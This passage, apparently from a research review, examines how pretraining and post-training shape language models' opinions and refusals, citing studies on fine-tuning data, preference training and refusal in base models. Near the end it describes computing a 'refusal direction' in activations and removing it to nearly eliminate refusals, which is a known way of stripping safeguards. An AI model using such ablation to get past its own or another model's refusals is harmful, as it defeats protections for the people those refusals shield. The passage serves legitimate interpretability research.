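Other research suggests that post-training largely determines the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these and agreed with 92% of the classifications.

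The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Neither of the two datasets was meant to teach political opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca is a synthetic set of general tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets themselves, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

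The second stage used preference data. Bhatia and colleagues tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, along with DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" change in values when it uses standard datasets, but their results for one such dataset, UltraFeedback, include some sizeable changes. The table gives the change in the probability of a supporting answer, in percentage points.

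| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The researchers count the 15-point effect of Alpaca on immigration as evidence that fine-tuning sets values, but SimPO's effect is larger. It would be safer to conclude that preference training often changes opinions less than fine-tuning does, especially with DPO.

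The researchers suspected that standard preference data has little effect because the preferred and rejected responses usually express similar values and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting response was always preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. When the opposing response was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition. PPO had almost no effect in either direction. Preference data can therefore greatly change a model's opinions if the paired responses express different values and the algorithm allows large changes.

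The synthetic data also shows that a model can know the arguments for a position without being disposed to take it, since the same Qwen model could argue both sides of thousands of questions. Bhatia and colleagues measured which side a model takes. They did not study pretraining, which they acknowledge may also introduce values.

### Changing the mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more closely. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They made eleven training sets, with the share of answers from one group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and fine-tuned three base models on them.

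Excluding answers that matched neither group, Llama 3.1 8B gave the Democratic majority's answer 0% to 99% of the time, depending on the share of Democratic answers in its training data. The test questions were rewordings of the training questions, so the model had effectively seen the answers. The models also tended to exaggerate the training mixture. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers might give Democratic answers 85% of the time. The choice and order of post-training methods affected this exaggeration more than the choice of base model did.

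On survey questions that the training data did not cover, opinions moved in the same direction but by less. This smaller effect is more informative about pretraining, because the fine-tuning answers did not include what Democrats think about those questions. The model presumably used what it had learned in pretraining about which opinions go together.

The order of training matters too. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed the model's existing preference almost completely. DPO on the same set left most of it in place, and the model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. For some starting models, no mixture of answers restored neutrality if the later training included GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in ENIGMA. A developer who has given a model an unwanted leaning may therefore find it hard to undo with preference data alone.

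Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from much larger models. It compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions trained only by pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe requests, excessive refusal and cheating on programming tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning added little to these behaviours in Gemini, but the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

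A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The behaviour may come partly from pretraining, or the remaining examples may still encourage it in ways that the filter misses.

These results are compatible with those on reward models. Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly changed the post-training data and found that it mattered. Christian and colleagues found that the underlying model also mattered when they changed it and kept the data the same. The experiments used very different measures, from single words to full answers, so comparing the sizes of the two effects makes little sense.

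### Assistant text in pretraining data

Tracing values to pretraining is also difficult because the web has accumulated many conversations between people and AI assistants since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A base model trained on recent text may have learned from the output of other, post-trained models, including their refusals. In that case, some of what the model seems to have learned from human text would come indirectly from preference data.

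Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, looked for signs of this by counting phrases in published training data. One was the familiar "as an AI language model". The counts per billion tokens were:

| Text | Use | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia, with text from before assistant transcripts became common | 0 |
| Dolma v1.7 | Close to the pretraining text of OLMo 2 | 0.28 |
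| Tülu 3 mixture | Supervised fine-tuning | about 2,400 to 2,900 |

The phrase was about 10,000 times as frequent in the fine-tuning data as in the newer pretraining data. At the rate given for Dolma, its 2.6 trillion tokens would contain about 730 occurrences.

OLMo 2 1B showed no steady increase in denials that it is conscious over four trillion tokens of pretraining, although Šekrst had expected a base model with newer pretraining data to pick up this habit. It did learn to write about chatbots, and nearly three-quarters of its first-person statements as an AI came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about one. After post-training, it answered "Are you conscious?" with a denial in 23 of 25 attempts.

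When Šekrst removed the chat formatting, the tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the base model did. The model had learned in pretraining how an AI character might speak, and post-training made it speak as that character when the input was formatted for an assistant. These are small models, and statements about consciousness are not the same as values, so refusals of harmful requests could arise differently.

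### Refusals in older base models

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* examines such refusals in three older models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The pretraining data of Qwen and Gemma could have included conversations with ChatGPT, but LLaMA 1, whose data predates ChatGPT's release, still refused about half of the requests.

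That result shows that a base model can refuse without having read any ChatGPT conversations, but not that it refuses for moral reasons. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, and when the researchers strengthened them artificially, the model often claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. One of the researchers suggests that people on the web often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" when they don't know the answer.

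The prompt can also matter more than the training data. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the turns of a user and an assistant. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals were again claims that it was unable to help.

The untuned Mistral 7B's refusal to discuss pranks in the SAMI experiments is hard to interpret. The model came out in 2023, so its pretraining text may include assistant conversations, but Mistral has not published that text. The prompt also contained a constitution about harmful requests. Either the conversations or the constitution could explain the refusal, and so could ordinary human writing in the pretraining text.

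Because of this uncertainty, SAMI may not be strictly free of preference data. Its training uses no rankings, but the link it strengthens may come partly from text written by models trained on rankings. One could check this by running SAMI on Pythia or another model whose pretraining text is public and predates such models. A failure would be hard to interpret, however, because Pythia also writes much worse than newer models.

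Filtering recent text avoids some of this problem. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data, their base model chose the misaligned action less often than one trained on unfiltered text. The filtered model must have learned much of what it needed for those choices from writing about other subjects, presumably including how people treat one another.

### Looking for refusal inside the network

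Behavioural tests can't show whether fine-tuning creates a new mechanism or strengthens an old one, so some researchers have looked inside the network. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that can be more or less strongly present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depends on one such direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

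*Base LLMs Refuse Too* applies their method to base models. The researchers averaged a model's activations on 32 harmful instructions and on 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as the refusal direction. To remove this direction from an activation $c$, they calculated

$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. If $c$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\hat{r}$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The part along the direction has gone and the rest is unchanged. The researchers could also add the direction to make refusals more likely.

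In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the direction from the chat model also worked in the base model. Adding it made the base models refuse most harmful requests and many harmless ones. Removing it almost eliminated their refusals. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. This is the best evidence here that pretraining supplies part of the mechanism behind a value-related behaviour, as well as the knowledge.

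The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. Adding the direction increased refusals, but removing it from the base model didn't stop them. Fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism more in this model because its pretraining text contained no ChatGPT conversations. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could also explain the results. Testing one older model isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

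Another approach is to limit which weights can change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) treats knowledge as superficial if a base model can show it after changes to only its final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into token probabilities. Such changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic language, but not for matching the tuned model on mathematics or TruthfulQA. So the base model's earlier layers must already contain most of what these safety tests require. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that it is arbitrary to count only knowledge in this form as superficial, and found shorter programs that worked better on mathematics.

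Neither approach fully separates knowledge of harm from the disposition to refuse. If a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, the two sets differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, so the direction between them could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Researchers could separate the two by including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. If one direction tracked harm and another tracked refusal, they could then check which one fine-tuning had changed.
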